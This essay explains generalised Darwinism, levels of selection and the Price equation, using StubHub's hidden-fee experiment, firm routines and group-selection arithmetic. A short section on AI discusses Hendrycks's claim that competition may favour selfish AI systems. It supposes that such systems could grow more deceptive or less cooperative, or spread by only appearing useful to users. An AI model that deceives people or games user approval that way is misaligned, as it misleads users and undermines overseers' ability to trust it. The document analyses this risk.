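# Generalised Darwinism and levels of selection: how competition among firms and AI systems can favour selfish behaviour

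## What it means for selection to favour selfishness

Generalised Darwinism is the view that Darwin's theory of natural selection applies to more than living things. If the members of a population differ, later members resemble the earlier ones they came from, and some kinds leave more successors than others, the mix of kinds will shift over time. On this view, the members can be finches, languages, business practices or computer programs. The theory of levels of selection addresses the fact that members of a population often live or work in groups, and a trait that helps the individual can harm the group, or the reverse.

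Darwin speculated that his principles might hold for languages and moral codes, as the economist Geoffrey Hodgson recounts in *Learning From Early Attempts to Generalize Darwinian Principles to Social Evolution* (2009). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), arguing that competition among companies and among militaries will tend to produce selfish AI systems. Judging that claim requires care, because "selection", "fitness" and "selfish" all have technical senses that differ from their everyday ones.

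### Lewontin's conditions

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and biologists now know versions of them as Lewontin's conditions:

1. Variation: the members of the population differ in some trait.
2. Retention: later members tend to resemble the earlier ones from which they derive.
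3. Differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of successors.

As long as all three principles hold, the population evolves. Lewontin pointed out that the principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on culturally as well as genetically. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster.

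The online resale of tickets in the United States shows the conditions at work among firms. The variation is in when a resale site shows the fee it adds to the seller's price, which can be in the first listing or only at checkout. StubHub, a leading site, began showing full prices from the start in January 2014. Fortune (2015) reported that the standard among resellers was to list a base price and add the fees at the last minute. Retention comes from habit and imitation, since a site tends to keep its pricing practice from month to month, and a site that wants to change can copy a rival.

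A StubHub experiment provides an unusually good measurement of the third condition. In August 2015 the company showed a random half of its American visitors its old pages, which added fees only at checkout, and showed the other half the full price throughout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results for several million users over about ten days. Visitors who saw the fees only at checkout spent almost 21% more than the others. They were 14% more likely to buy anything, and those who did buy chose more expensive seats. Experience reduced the effect only a little, and the gap in spending was still 15% among people who had already visited the site ten times or more.

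StubHub went back to showing fees late in the purchase that autumn. Laura Dooley, its head of government relations, later explained why at a White House meeting on hidden charges (Dooley (2023), in *StubHub Remarks for the White House Convening on the Economic Case*). She said the company had expected its rivals to show full prices too, but they did not. Buyers mistook StubHub's full prices for base prices and thought them high, and StubHub lost market share to its rivals. This is the company's own account, given while it was asking for a federal rule, but the experiment makes it easy to believe.

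Extra revenue is different from fitness, which is how many copies or successors a variant leaves compared with its rivals. The fitness of late fees is therefore measured by how many sites use them, or by how much of the market those sites serve. The 21% is the reason a manager would copy the practice. If managers ignored revenue, and sites with more revenue neither grew nor outlasted the rest, a practice could earn more without having higher fitness.

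In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reviewed the standard wordings of these conditions and found that each needs some revision. Three of his points matter for firms and software.

Lewontin's 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strict. If tall animals have more young this year and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage by then. Likewise, late fees can spread through an industry this year because they are profitable now, even if a new law later makes them unprofitable.

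Selection also depends on how quickly things reproduce. Suppose one kind of cell splits in two every day and another every second day. The first kind doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, so after ten days a single cell of the first kind has 1,024 descendants and a single cell of the second has 32. Counting offspring per cell would miss this difference, because every cell leaves exactly two. Anything that produces new versions quickly has the same advantage as the first kind of cell.

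If disease kills one type more than another, the mix of types changes, but Godfrey-Smith treats this as only part of evolution by natural selection. Similarly, a wave of bankruptcies among sites with upfront prices would change the industry once, and the change would continue only if someone copied the survivors.

Selection among firms can work through copying, even when no firm fails. Hodgson credits this observation to the philosopher David Ritchie, who noted in the 1890s that people pick up habits by imitation, so a custom can die out while the people who practised it live on. StubHub, for example, survived the end of its upfront pricing. In this case, a population of pricing practices (economists would call them routines) evolved, and the firms carried them.

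### Selfishness without a motive

A lioness is less ready to mate while she is raising young cubs, so male lions often kill cubs fathered by another male. Hendrycks cites an estimate that infanticide accounts for a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made lions gentle to every cub would become less common, because the lions that killed cubs would father more young. Killing cubs is selfish in the evolutionary sense because it helps the lion propagate at the expense of others, even if he feels no malice and doesn't understand its effect.

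The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* likewise defines altruism by its effects on reproduction. An organism behaves altruistically when it raises the expected number of offspring of others and lowers its own. For example, a vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns the rest of the troop but draws the predator's attention to itself. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, because they leave no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen reproduce, presumably without intending to. Conversely, giving to charity out of pure kindness is not altruistic in the biological sense if it doesn't reduce the giver's number of descendants.

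Much helpful behaviour is not altruistic either. *Altruism* (Foster, 2008) sorts social actions by their effect on the lifetime reproduction of the actor and of the recipient. An action is mutualistic if both gain, and selfish if the actor gains while the recipient loses. If the actor gains nothing or loses, the action is altruistic when the recipient benefits and spiteful when the recipient suffers. Mutualism is easy to explain, since an individual who drops the behaviour is worse off. Altruism is harder to explain because an individual who drops it is better off. If better brakes attract enough customers to more than cover their cost, competition will spread them even if no carmaker is altruistic. But a carmaker whose cleaner exhaust benefits only strangers downwind would do better to drop it, so competition does not explain that behaviour as easily.

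Products can be selfish in this sense too. A web browser that displaces another increases its own propagation at the other's expense, without any ill will. This kind of selfishness isn't necessarily bad for humanity. If the new browser is faster and safer, the losing product's makers are worse off, but millions of users are better off. Late ticket fees, by contrast, benefit the site and make the buyer pay more. A claim that selection favours selfish products is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is made worse off. "Favours" is also a figure of speech, meaning only that one variant comes to make up a larger share of the population.

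### Selection and choice

An obvious objection to explaining the StubHub case in Darwinian terms is that it seems unnecessary, because managers ran a test, read the figures and made a decision.

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population, and choices made by people or firms can be among its causes. Godfrey-Smith remarks that preference plays a key part in many cases of natural selection, whether or not humans are involved; peahens choosing mates would be an example. He also does not require variation to be random. Selection can still operate on deliberately designed variants, though it then explains less. If a firm could foresee the winning practice and adopt it at once, selection would have almost no role.

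In the ticket trade, buyers chose tickets and managers chose page designs, but nobody chose the industry standard of showing fees late in the purchase. StubHub had tried to establish upfront fees as the standard, and when that failed, it asked for a rule that would bind every seller at once. Such a rule is a deliberate choice to change the conditions of selection, since a large enough fine for hiding fees would make the practice no longer worth copying.

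Natural and artificial selection differ less than their names suggest. In artificial selection somebody, such as a pigeon breeder, sets the criterion and decides which variants to copy. In natural selection nobody sets a criterion, and success depends on the surroundings. Godfrey-Smith thinks the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology, because Lewontin's conditions cover both. StubHub's experiment was artificial selection on a small scale, since the company tried two designs, compared the takings and kept one. But it cared so much about takings partly because customers were leaving for its rivals, so this artificial selection took place within natural selection among firms. The distinction still matters in practice, because a breeder who dislikes the results can change the criterion if they can afford to.

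### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of the case in which selfishness spreads and leaves everyone worse off. In early 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of prisoners and their sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

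The version below uses the illustrative figures from *Biological Altruism*. Organisms meet once, in pairs. An altruist (in game theory, a cooperator) helps its partner but reduces its own fitness by doing so, while a selfish organism (a defector) does not help. Each cell gives the fitness payoff to the type named on the left.

| | Partner is altruistic | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 11 | 0 |
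| **Selfish** | 20 | 5 |

Two altruists get 11 each and two selfish organisms get 5 each, so a population of altruists does more than twice as well as a selfish one. But a selfish organism always does better than an altruist would with the same partner. It gets 20 instead of 11 with an altruistic partner, and 5 instead of 0 with a selfish one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for any numbers that keep this order, from best to worst: exploiting a helper, mutual help, mutual selfishness, and being exploited.

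Now let pairs form at random in a large population, and let *x* be the share of altruists. Every organism, of either type, then has the same chance *x* of meeting an altruist. The average payoffs are:

- altruists: 11*x* + 0(1 − *x*) = 11*x*
- selfish types: 20*x* + 5(1 − *x*) = 5 + 15*x*

The selfish type's lead over altruists is 5 + 4*x*, which is positive for every possible value of *x*, so altruists do worse in every mixture of the two.

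Suppose that each type's share in the next round is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. This rule underlies the replicator dynamics, the standard equations of the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the rule applies to culture as well as biology, since it can describe people dropping a strategy that does worse than average. If 90% of the population are altruists at the start, they average 9.9 and the selfish minority averages 18.5, so the altruists' share falls to 83% after one round. It is 56% after three rounds, 18% after five and under 1% after seven. Selection makes the population worse off at every step, with the average payoff falling from 10.8 to about 5.5 over those seven rounds and continuing towards 5. If fitness depended mostly on things outside the game, the altruists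 would decline more slowly but still disappear.

In the cultural version, the decline happens because players imitate whoever is doing well. They see the selfish player's payoff of 20 and copy its behaviour, even though it left its partner with 0, because the copying rule depends only on the payoff of the player being copied.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that players meet at random. If altruists met only altruists, they would earn 11 each while selfish players earned 5, and altruists would take over. Repeated meetings can also change the outcome, because players can then refuse to help those who did not help before. The model therefore shows that competition favours selfishness when helpers can neither find one another nor hold anyone to account, not that it always does so.

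Not every regrettable practice among firms is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Showing fees late made StubHub's visitors more likely to buy, and it is quite possible that ticket sites do better when all of them hide their fees and that only buyers lose. If so, the sites would have less reason to welcome a rule against hiding fees than players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would all gain from a rule that made everyone cooperate.

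### Two questions about AI

Competition in AI acts on at least two populations. One is developers, who spend different amounts on safety, imitate one another, and gain or lose customers and investment. Another is AI systems, which vary in behaviour, descend from earlier versions, and spread when people adopt them or build on them. Hendrycks expects competition to push people to hand over control and to push AI systems towards selfish traits. These claims need separate evidence. Competition might make developers behave worse, for instance by cutting back on safety, and it might also make AI systems behave worse, for instance by becoming more deceptive or less cooperative towards people.

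The answers can differ because developers and AI systems may succeed by different criteria. Suppose developers race one another and skimp on testing, but customers quickly abandon any system that lies to them or wrecks their files. Developers then behave worse, while the systems that spread are fairly well behaved. Or suppose every developer maintains its safety budget and chooses between versions of its system by asking users which one they prefer. Hendrycks observes that a product can win adoption by only appearing useful. If users cannot distinguish appearing useful from being useful, versions that are good at appearing useful will spread, and the systems will get worse even though no developer has become less careful.

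Competition among companies and selection among AI systems can reinforce each other, since a developer that tests less is less likely to notice which traits its selection process favours. But evidence that companies under pressure cut safety spending does not by itself show that selection favours selfish AI systems. A law requiring the same minimum testing of every developer could end a race to cut corners, while versions would still survive or disappear according to users' preferences.

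## How Darwin's theory is extended to culture and firms

Writers began applying natural selection to society during Darwin's lifetime. In 1872 the English journalist Walter Bagehot used it to explain the fortunes of nations, and in 1899 the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that institutions undergo selection too. These efforts had little lasting influence. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, attribute this to the fight between Darwinians and creationists, which overshadowed such work.

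The psychologist Donald Campbell revived the idea in 1965. He described social change as a process of variation, selection and retention, and argued that biological evolution is only one instance of that process. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed the "meme", a unit of culture that passes from one mind to another. He later coined the phrase "universal Darwinism", arguing that life anywhere in the universe would follow the same rules as life on Earth.

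In economics, the main work is Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, firms mostly follow routines, such as established ways of hiring, pricing or scheduling production, and rarely work out the best possible course of action. Nelson and Winter likened these routines to genes. A firm can also search for better routines, and the search itself follows routines. Profitable firms expand, so their routines govern a growing share of the industry.

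Scholz and Reydon (2013) write in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism* that Nelson and Winter treated the comparison with biology only as a useful analogy. Hodgson and Knudsen made a stronger claim in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), that industries really do evolve in Darwin's sense, because they share certain abstract features with populations of organisms.

*In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) uses examples from physics to distinguish analogy from generalisation. One economic model represents the flow of money by water running through transparent tubes. This analogy fails wherever money behaves unlike water. Newton's laws of motion, by contrast, apply to planets, rockets and billiard balls despite the differences between them. If Darwin's principles are general in this way, the fact that firms have no DNA does not refute them.

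Aldrich and colleagues restrict Darwinian principles to populations whose members differ, face scarce resources, and can keep and pass on solutions to their problems. This is narrower than Lewontin's conditions, which do not require scarcity, but it still includes every biological species, many human institutions, and the self-replicating machines that the mathematician John von Neumann described in theory.

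### Replicators and interactors

The philosopher David Hull distinguished two roles in natural selection, the replicator and the interactor. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure largely intact from copy to copy. An interactor, such as a deer, interacts as a whole with its environment, and its success or failure affects how many copies its replicators leave. For example, when a hard winter kills deer, it changes which genes are common in the next generation.

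Hodgson and Knudsen treat the firm as an interactor and its routines as replicators. Customers, lenders and courts deal with the firm as a unit. If it does well, its routines become more common because it expands or other firms copy it.

A routine, by their definition, is a disposition to behave in a certain way rather than the behaviour itself. When a factory closes for the weekend, its routines persist even though nobody is carrying them out, and the right cues set them going again on Monday morning. Routines belong to groups and link the habits of individual members, so that one worker's action prompts the next worker's habit. A newcomer who replaces either worker has to learn that worker's part.

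The pair of terms also helps separate inheritance from contagion. Replication requires that the recipient gain a new capacity that it could pass on. A dog that catches fleas from another dog has not inherited them, and someone who laughs because everyone else is laughing has not learned how to laugh.

Hodgson and Knudsen give four conditions that anything must meet to count as an interactor. Let ε be a small probability:

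1. If the interactor perishes, each of its replicators perishes too, with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
2. The replicators are parts of the interactor and deal with the outside world through it.
3. For any other replicator or interactor, the chance that its end would bring down this interactor is below ε, and so is the chance of the reverse.
4. The interactor's properties determine how many successors its replicators can expect to have in a given environment.

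A firm roughly meets these conditions. If it goes bankrupt and closes, its version of a routine disappears, even if copies survive elsewhere. Its employees' personal habits are not among its replicators, because people keep them when they leave. A team inside the firm usually fails the third condition, because it would break up if the firm did.

Mergers are hard to fit into this scheme. A mouse dies when a cat eats it, but a firm's teams can continue to work inside the company that buys it. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore do not count a merger as the death of a firm, though they add that the firm's routines seldom survive intact.

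### The spread of a routine

Suppose the manager of a sandwich shop is tired of long lunchtime queues and sends an employee down the line to take orders early. Other shops take orders only at the counter, so there is variation among the shops. The new practice becomes a routine once the staff do it without prompting, teach it to new colleagues and continue it after the manager leaves.

The routine can spread when the owner opens a second shop and trains its staff the same way, when two employees leave to start their own shop, or when a rival hires the manager, pays a consultant or watches from the queue. These all count as replication if the original helped cause the copy and supplied the information that makes the two alike. A rival who thought of the same routine independently would not have replicated it.

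Copying an organisation is harder than copying a person, because much of what its members know is tacit, meaning they can do it but could not write it down. When nobody is sure which details matter, it is safer to copy them all, which may be why many firms expand by cloning themselves as exactly as they can. Hodgson's *Understanding Organizational Evolution* (2013) describes the chipmaker Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy, under which a new factory reproduces the development plant's equipment, suppliers, training methods and even plumbing.

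Selection by profit occurs when shops that take orders early make more money and the extra money leads to more shops or more imitators. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 shops have the routine, their number grows by 10% a year, and the number of other shops stays constant. After ten years, about 22% of shops have the routine. If a tenth of the remaining shops also notice the higher profits and adopt the routine each year, its share after ten years is about 80%. The example shows that a practice can spread much faster when competitors can copy it.

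Selection can happen inside a firm as well as in the market. A sandwich chain's head office might compare its branches and impose the practice with the best results on all of them. Campbell called this "vicarious selection", because a manager's judgement stands in for selection by the outside environment. That judgement can be wrong. If head office looks only at waiting times, it may spread a routine that shortens queues but gets many orders wrong.

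### How cultural transmission differs from genetic transmission

An animal inherits its genes once, from its parents, whereas a firm can copy its accounting methods from one company and its hiring practices from another, and replace both the next year. Copying between existing organisations is common in business, while inheritance by offspring matters relatively more in biology.

Firms and people often copy whoever seems successful or has high status. This speeds up the spread of practices that work, but it can also spread useless ones. A shop owner who admires a thriving chain may copy its uniforms as well as its way of taking orders. The uniforms would then be a correlated trait, one that spreads only because it is tied to another trait under selection.

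Habits and genes also differ in how they are copied. Cells copy the gene itself, while a person learning a habit can observe only the behaviour it produces and has to build a similar habit through practice. Two people can therefore share a habit even though their brains store it differently. Learning from behaviour allows more errors, but it also allows people to pass on improvements they have made. A shop that has refined its way of taking orders can pass on the refined version, whereas a deer that has learned to avoid a road does not pass on that learning through its genes.

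### Foresight and acquired traits

Differences like these lead some economists to doubt that Darwin's theory applies to business at all, since managers, unlike genes, make plans. Hodgson replies that Darwin did not exclude intentions and required only that they have causes, like everything else. Aldrich and colleagues add that inventing a practice is a different process from finding out whether it succeeds, even when people do both.

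Researchers disagree about how much of the change in an industry comes from planning and how much from selection. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that established organisations are so slow to change that industries evolve mainly as new firms are founded and old ones fail. Scholars of business strategy tend to put more weight on firms' ability to adapt. Hodgson regards this as an empirical question, which seems right, since Darwin's principles don't determine the answer.

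A related objection is that social change is Lamarckian. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck is remembered for the idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so that a blacksmith's children would be born with stronger arms. Biologists have largely abandoned the idea, but firms appear to do something similar when they learn from experience and teach the lesson to a new branch. Nelson and Winter called their own theory Lamarckian.

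Darwin, however, also believed that acquired traits could be inherited, so the two theories are compatible. Dawkins went further and argued that Lamarck's theory depends on Darwin's. Bodies acquire scars and worn joints as well as strong muscles, so if offspring inherit acquired traits, we still need to explain why the useful changes persist and the harmful ones do not. Firms likewise pick up pointless meetings and bad suppliers along with good ideas, and selection can help to explain which of them last.

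Selection stops working if routines change too much. If every shop rewrote its routines every week, a successful routine would be gone before anyone could copy it. Hodgson and Knudsen accept this and say that whether routines are stable enough for meaningful replication is an empirical question.

### Whether culture has replicators

Nobody has found a unit of culture as clear as the gene. Dawkins proposed the meme, but its supporters disagree about whether a meme is an idea, an instruction or a piece of behaviour. Supporters of generalised Darwinism also disagree about what the replicators and interactors are. *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* has six authors, three of whom had previously argued that firms are interactors and that habits and routines are replicators. Others in the field treat ideas as the replicators and people or groups as the interactors.

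The problem grows as the scheme expands. *Darwin's Conjecture* lists six levels of replicator, including laws and scientific knowledge, and four levels of interactor. In a review on his economics blog, Collins (2013) praised the book's early definitions but found that much of their crispness disappeared when it reached these levels.

One reply is that replicators need not be as accurate as genes. Aldrich and colleagues cite work by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd showing that cultures can adapt and accumulate improvements even when people copy each other unreliably. Pressure to conform also helps, since colleagues will usually correct a new employee who learns a routine badly.

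Perhaps a better reply is that selection doesn't strictly need replicators, since Lewontin's condition of retention requires only resemblance. Godfrey-Smith prefers the looser idea of reproduction, which the philosopher Matt Gers has used to argue that even bicycles form evolving populations. In *Underqualified*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2011) answered that male and female bicycles could be kept together, oiled and polished, and would still rust without producing offspring. To understand how bicycles evolve, one has to look at the people who know how to make and use them.

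In the same reply, Hodgson and Knudsen denied that all evolution requires replicators. They claimed that complexity can keep growing without limit only with a special kind of replicator, which carries program-like instructions for building or guiding its host. The lack of an agreed unit of culture is therefore a serious problem for that claim, but much less of one for the simpler claim that one business practice can displace another by selection.

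### Whether firms form Darwinian populations

Thomas Reydon, a philosopher, and Markus Scholz argued in 2009 that Hannan and Freeman's approach, known as organizational ecology, was not Darwinian. It defines a population as a set of organisations that share a form, such as all the breweries in a country. If a brewery turns into something new, it drops out of the set by definition, so the population can never evolve into anything very different.

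Denise Dollimore, a scholar of business strategy, agreed that this definition was a mistake but thought organizational ecology could be repaired. In *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique* (2013), she proposed that the theory's supporters add the missing account of inheritance by treating routines as replicators and firms as interactors.

Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, accepted that routines might be replicators but objected to treating firms like organisms. Organisms belong to a population because they descend from and mate with one another, and successful ones have offspring that resemble them. Firms, they wrote, "do not breed true" and do not breed at all. They also saw no reason why routines should pass mainly between organisations of the same kind.

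Dollimore (2013), in a reply also titled *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, argued that some firms do have offspring. Employees who leave to found a competitor take routines with them, and research on makers of hard disk drives found that know-how from the parent firm mattered to the survival of such spin-offs. Franchises are deliberate copies of a parent business. She also suggested that mergers are a form of mating. She argued that Reydon and Scholz demanded a close match with biology when the theory requires only shared principles.

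Spin-offs and franchises are good examples of firms reproducing, but they cover only part of how business practices spread. StubHub's rivals were not its offshoots, and a rival can copy a pricing practice without descending from the firm that invented it. The lack of descent matters less if the evolving population consists of practices, as in the ticket case, because Lewontin's conditions can then hold even if firms never reproduce.

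Reydon and Scholz have a point about longer periods. A biological population is fairly well protected from outside genes, which gives small improvements time to build up. An industry that borrows freely from everywhere may lose an improvement before anyone can add to it. So even where selection clearly makes one practice more common, it may not produce cumulative design as it does in living things.

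### Whether the framework is too abstract to explain anything

The economist Ulrich Witt instead proposes the continuity hypothesis, that biological evolution produced human beings and still limits what their cultures can do, but that culture changes within those limits by its own processes. Witt and Christian Cordes think the spread of new ideas drives cultural change more than selection does. Aldrich and colleagues treat this as a claim about which effect is larger. The Price equation, a formula that separates the effect of selection from that of changes in transmission, allows either to be larger.

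Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011), in *Can Darwinism be "Generalized" and of what use would this be?*, raise the more basic objection that variation, inheritance and selection are too abstract to explain any actual change. They argue that explaining a change requires specific hypotheses, which do not follow from the three principles and are no easier to find with their help. Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory*, call the framework "both restrictive and empty". They consider it restrictive because it rules out other theories of evolution without any examination of their merits, such as the theory that variation itself runs in a fixed direction.

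Scholz and Reydon add that supporters of generalised Darwinism rarely say what they want to explain. They could be explaining why an industry contains so many kinds of firm, why firms suit their surroundings, or how quickly new firms appear, and these questions need different explanations.

Supporters concede much of this. *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) says that Darwinian principles are always necessary for explaining such systems but never sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues give the example that natural selection alone does not explain why some bird species have drab feathers and others have bright ones. One also needs to know that drab feathers hide a bird from predators, or that bright ones attract mates.

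The critics seem right that the framework yields no predictions by itself, but it is still a useful guide to what a proper explanation must contain. Anyone who claims that competition favours a certain practice has to identify where the variants come from, how the practice spreads from one firm to another, and why some variants leave more copies. Reydon (2025) takes a more modest view, describing the use of evolutionary theory outside biology as a general style of thinking rather than a straightforward application of the theory.

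Where Lewontin's conditions hold, one can expect selection to act, but its speed and direction depend on the details. In the sandwich example, if 1% of the remaining shops adopted the routine each year instead of 10%, the routine's share after ten years would be 33% instead of 80%. Aldrich and colleagues also stress that the winning practice will not necessarily be moral or optimal.

The same practice can spread in one market and disappear in another. Suppose some food manufacturers test every batch for contamination and others do not. If supermarkets inspect their suppliers and drop the careless ones, testing brings in contracts and competitors copy it. If nobody outside the factory can tell the difference, testing is only a cost, and a manufacturer that gives it up can charge less and take its rivals' customers. Both markets have variation, retention and differential fitness, so we need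 to know about the buyers to predict which practice will spread.

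## How selection on individuals and on groups can pull in opposite directions

A trait can become rarer within every group and still become more common in the whole population if the groups with more of it grow fast enough. That did not happen in the prisoner's dilemma with random pairs, because altruists were no more likely than selfish organisms to have an altruistic partner. When altruists tend to be grouped together, altruism becomes more common overall if the faster growth of their groups outweighs the fall in their share within each group.

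The Price equation is the standard tool for comparing the effects of selection on individuals and on groups. George Price introduced this mathematical treatment of selection in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), and two years later he extended it to populations divided into groups.

### The Price equation

The equation gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. For each parent, let

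- *z* be its trait value, such as its height;
- *w* be its relative fitness, meaning its offspring's share of the next generation divided by its own share of the present one;
- Δ*z* be the difference between its offspring's average trait value and its own.

Write E for an average over all the parents. E(*w*) is always 1, because the shares add up to 1 in both generations. The derivation then takes three steps:

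1. Each parent's offspring have an average trait value of *z* + Δ*z*, and they count in proportion to *w*. The average of the whole new generation is therefore E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
2. Subtracting the parents' average, E(*z*), gives the change: E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
3. Since E(*w*) = 1, we can write E(*z*) as E(*w*)E(*z*). The first two terms become E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*), which is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*.

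The result is the Price equation:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the part due to selection. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term is the part due to transmission, and it is zero if offspring match their parents on average.

For example, suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and half are 20 cm. The tall ones leave three times as many offspring, and poor soil makes every offspring 1 cm shorter than its parent. The relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance is 2.5 cm and the transmission term is −1 cm, so the average height rises from 15 cm to 16.5 cm. Counting the offspring directly gives the same average, since a quarter of them are 9 cm tall and three quarters are 19 cm.

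### Two levels of selection

The equation also works if the "parents" are whole groups. Let *P* be a group's share of altruists, *W* the average fitness of its members divided by the average in the whole population, and Δ*P* the change in the share of altruists inside the group. For groups of equal size,

change in overall share of altruists = Cov(*W*, *P*) + E(*W*Δ*P*)

The first term of the Price equation is between-group selection, which is positive if groups with more altruists grow faster. The second is the average change inside the groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more. Frank (2018) explains in *The Price Equation Program* that this second term represents selection among the individuals within each group. At the level of groups, it looks like imperfect copying. A group that was 80% altruistic produces one that is slightly less altruistic, because the selfish members had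 more young.

In a simple example, one group of 100 has 80 altruists and another group of 100 has 20. Everyone has a base fitness of 10, meaning 10 offspring, and offspring are always of the same type as their parent. Being an altruist lowers fitness by 1. Every member of a group, altruist or not, gains fitness equal to 5 times the group's share of altruists, which is 4 in the first group and 1 in the second.

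| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Fitness of an altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Fitness of a selfish member | 14 | 11 | 11.6 on average |
| Offspring of altruists | 1,040 | 200 | 1,240 |
| Offspring of selfish members | 280 | 880 | 1,160 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most altruists live in the group that grows faster. An altruist is always 1 behind a selfish member of the same group, but the average altruist is 0.8 ahead of the average selfish individual.

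Dividing each group's average fitness, 13.2 and 10.8, by the overall average of 12 gives *W* = 1.1 and *W* = 0.9. The first group is 0.1 above average in relative fitness and 0.3 above average in its share of altruists, and the second is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.030. The within-group part is the average of 1.1 × (−0.0121) and 0.9 × (−0.0148), or about −0.013. The two parts add up to +0.017, which is the rise in the overall share of altruists from 50% to 51.7%.

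### When altruism spreads

The same calculation works for any cost *c* and benefit *b*, where each member gains *b* times *P*, its group's share of altruists. A group's average fitness is then 10 + (*b* − *c*)*P*, so groups differ in average fitness only because they differ in *P*.

The variance of the trait measures how much individuals differ. Score each altruist 1 and each selfish individual 0. The total variance, *V*, is the sum of a part between groups, *V*b, and a part within them, *V*w. In the example, the groups' shares lie 0.3 either side of the average, so *V*b is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance inside each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the total is 0.25. Leaving out the division by average fitness, which does not affect the sign,

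- the between-group part is (*b* − *c*)*V*b;
- the within-group part is −*cV*w, because an altruist is always *c* behind its selfish neighbours.

Added together, they make *bV*b − *c*(*V*b + *V*w), or *bV*b − *cV*. Altruism therefore spreads when

*V*b / *V* > *c* / *b*

In the example, the between-group share of the variance is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, which exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, 1 / 5 = 0.2, so altruism spreads. If the groups had started with 60 and 40 altruists, that share would have been only 0.04, and the proportion of altruists would have fallen from 50% to 48.3%, even though the help was just as valuable.

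The biologist W. D. Hamilton found this condition in 1975, using Price's method. In *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, Beheim and Bell (2024) explain that when costs and benefits simply add up, the between-group share, which population geneticists call *F*ST, summarises how strongly altruists cluster together. *F*ST is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group contains only one type.

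### Hamilton's rule and assortment

Hamilton was already known for his rule that a costly act of help to a relative spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* the cost to the helper and *r* their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. The helper may leave fewer offspring, but the sibling is likely to carry the same gene.

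The condition for altruism to spread in groups is Hamilton's rule, with the between-group share of variance as *r*. In the example, the average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruistic, because 80 of the 100 altruists are in the first group and 20 in the second. The average selfish individual lives in a group that is 32% altruistic. The difference, 0.36, equals the between-group share of variance. The benefit of 5 multiplied by 0.36 is 1.8, which is greater than the cost of 1, so the condition is met.

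Relatedness in this sense measures assortment, the degree to which altruists interact with each other more often than they would by chance. Family ties are one cause of assortment, but altruists could also seek each other out, or people in the same group could copy each other's habits. Relatedness is negative when individuals are less like their partners than like the population at large. Gardner notes that the discovery that relatedness can be negative led to a theory of how spite evolves.

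Hamilton's rule splits the same change into different parts. In the example, the fitness altruists lose by helping contributes −0.021, and the extra help they receive from living among other altruists contributes +0.0375. The total is again +0.017. Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, and that biologists' long quarrel over them involved little real disagreement.

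An assortment of 0.36 is high compared with real human societies. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured 49 cultural traits among 759 people from herding societies in Kenya. Between pairs of ethnolinguistic groups, *F*ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. Between clans, or between territorial sections of one people, it was never above 0.058. For selection to favour an altruistic practice, its benefit would have to be almost 5 times its cost at 0.215, and more than 17 times at 0.058. These figures are averages over many traits, so a particular norm of helping could be more or less clustered.

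### Why groups have to keep forming anew

The gain in the example does not last if nobody moves between the two groups and the payoffs stay the same. The overall share of altruists rises to 59% after eight generations, then falls. It is back to about 50% after seventeen generations and continues towards zero.

The gain ends because the first group comes to make up most of the population. Selection then has less difference between groups to act on, while selfish members keep gaining within each group. After eight generations, the between-group share of variance has fallen from 0.36 to 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.2.

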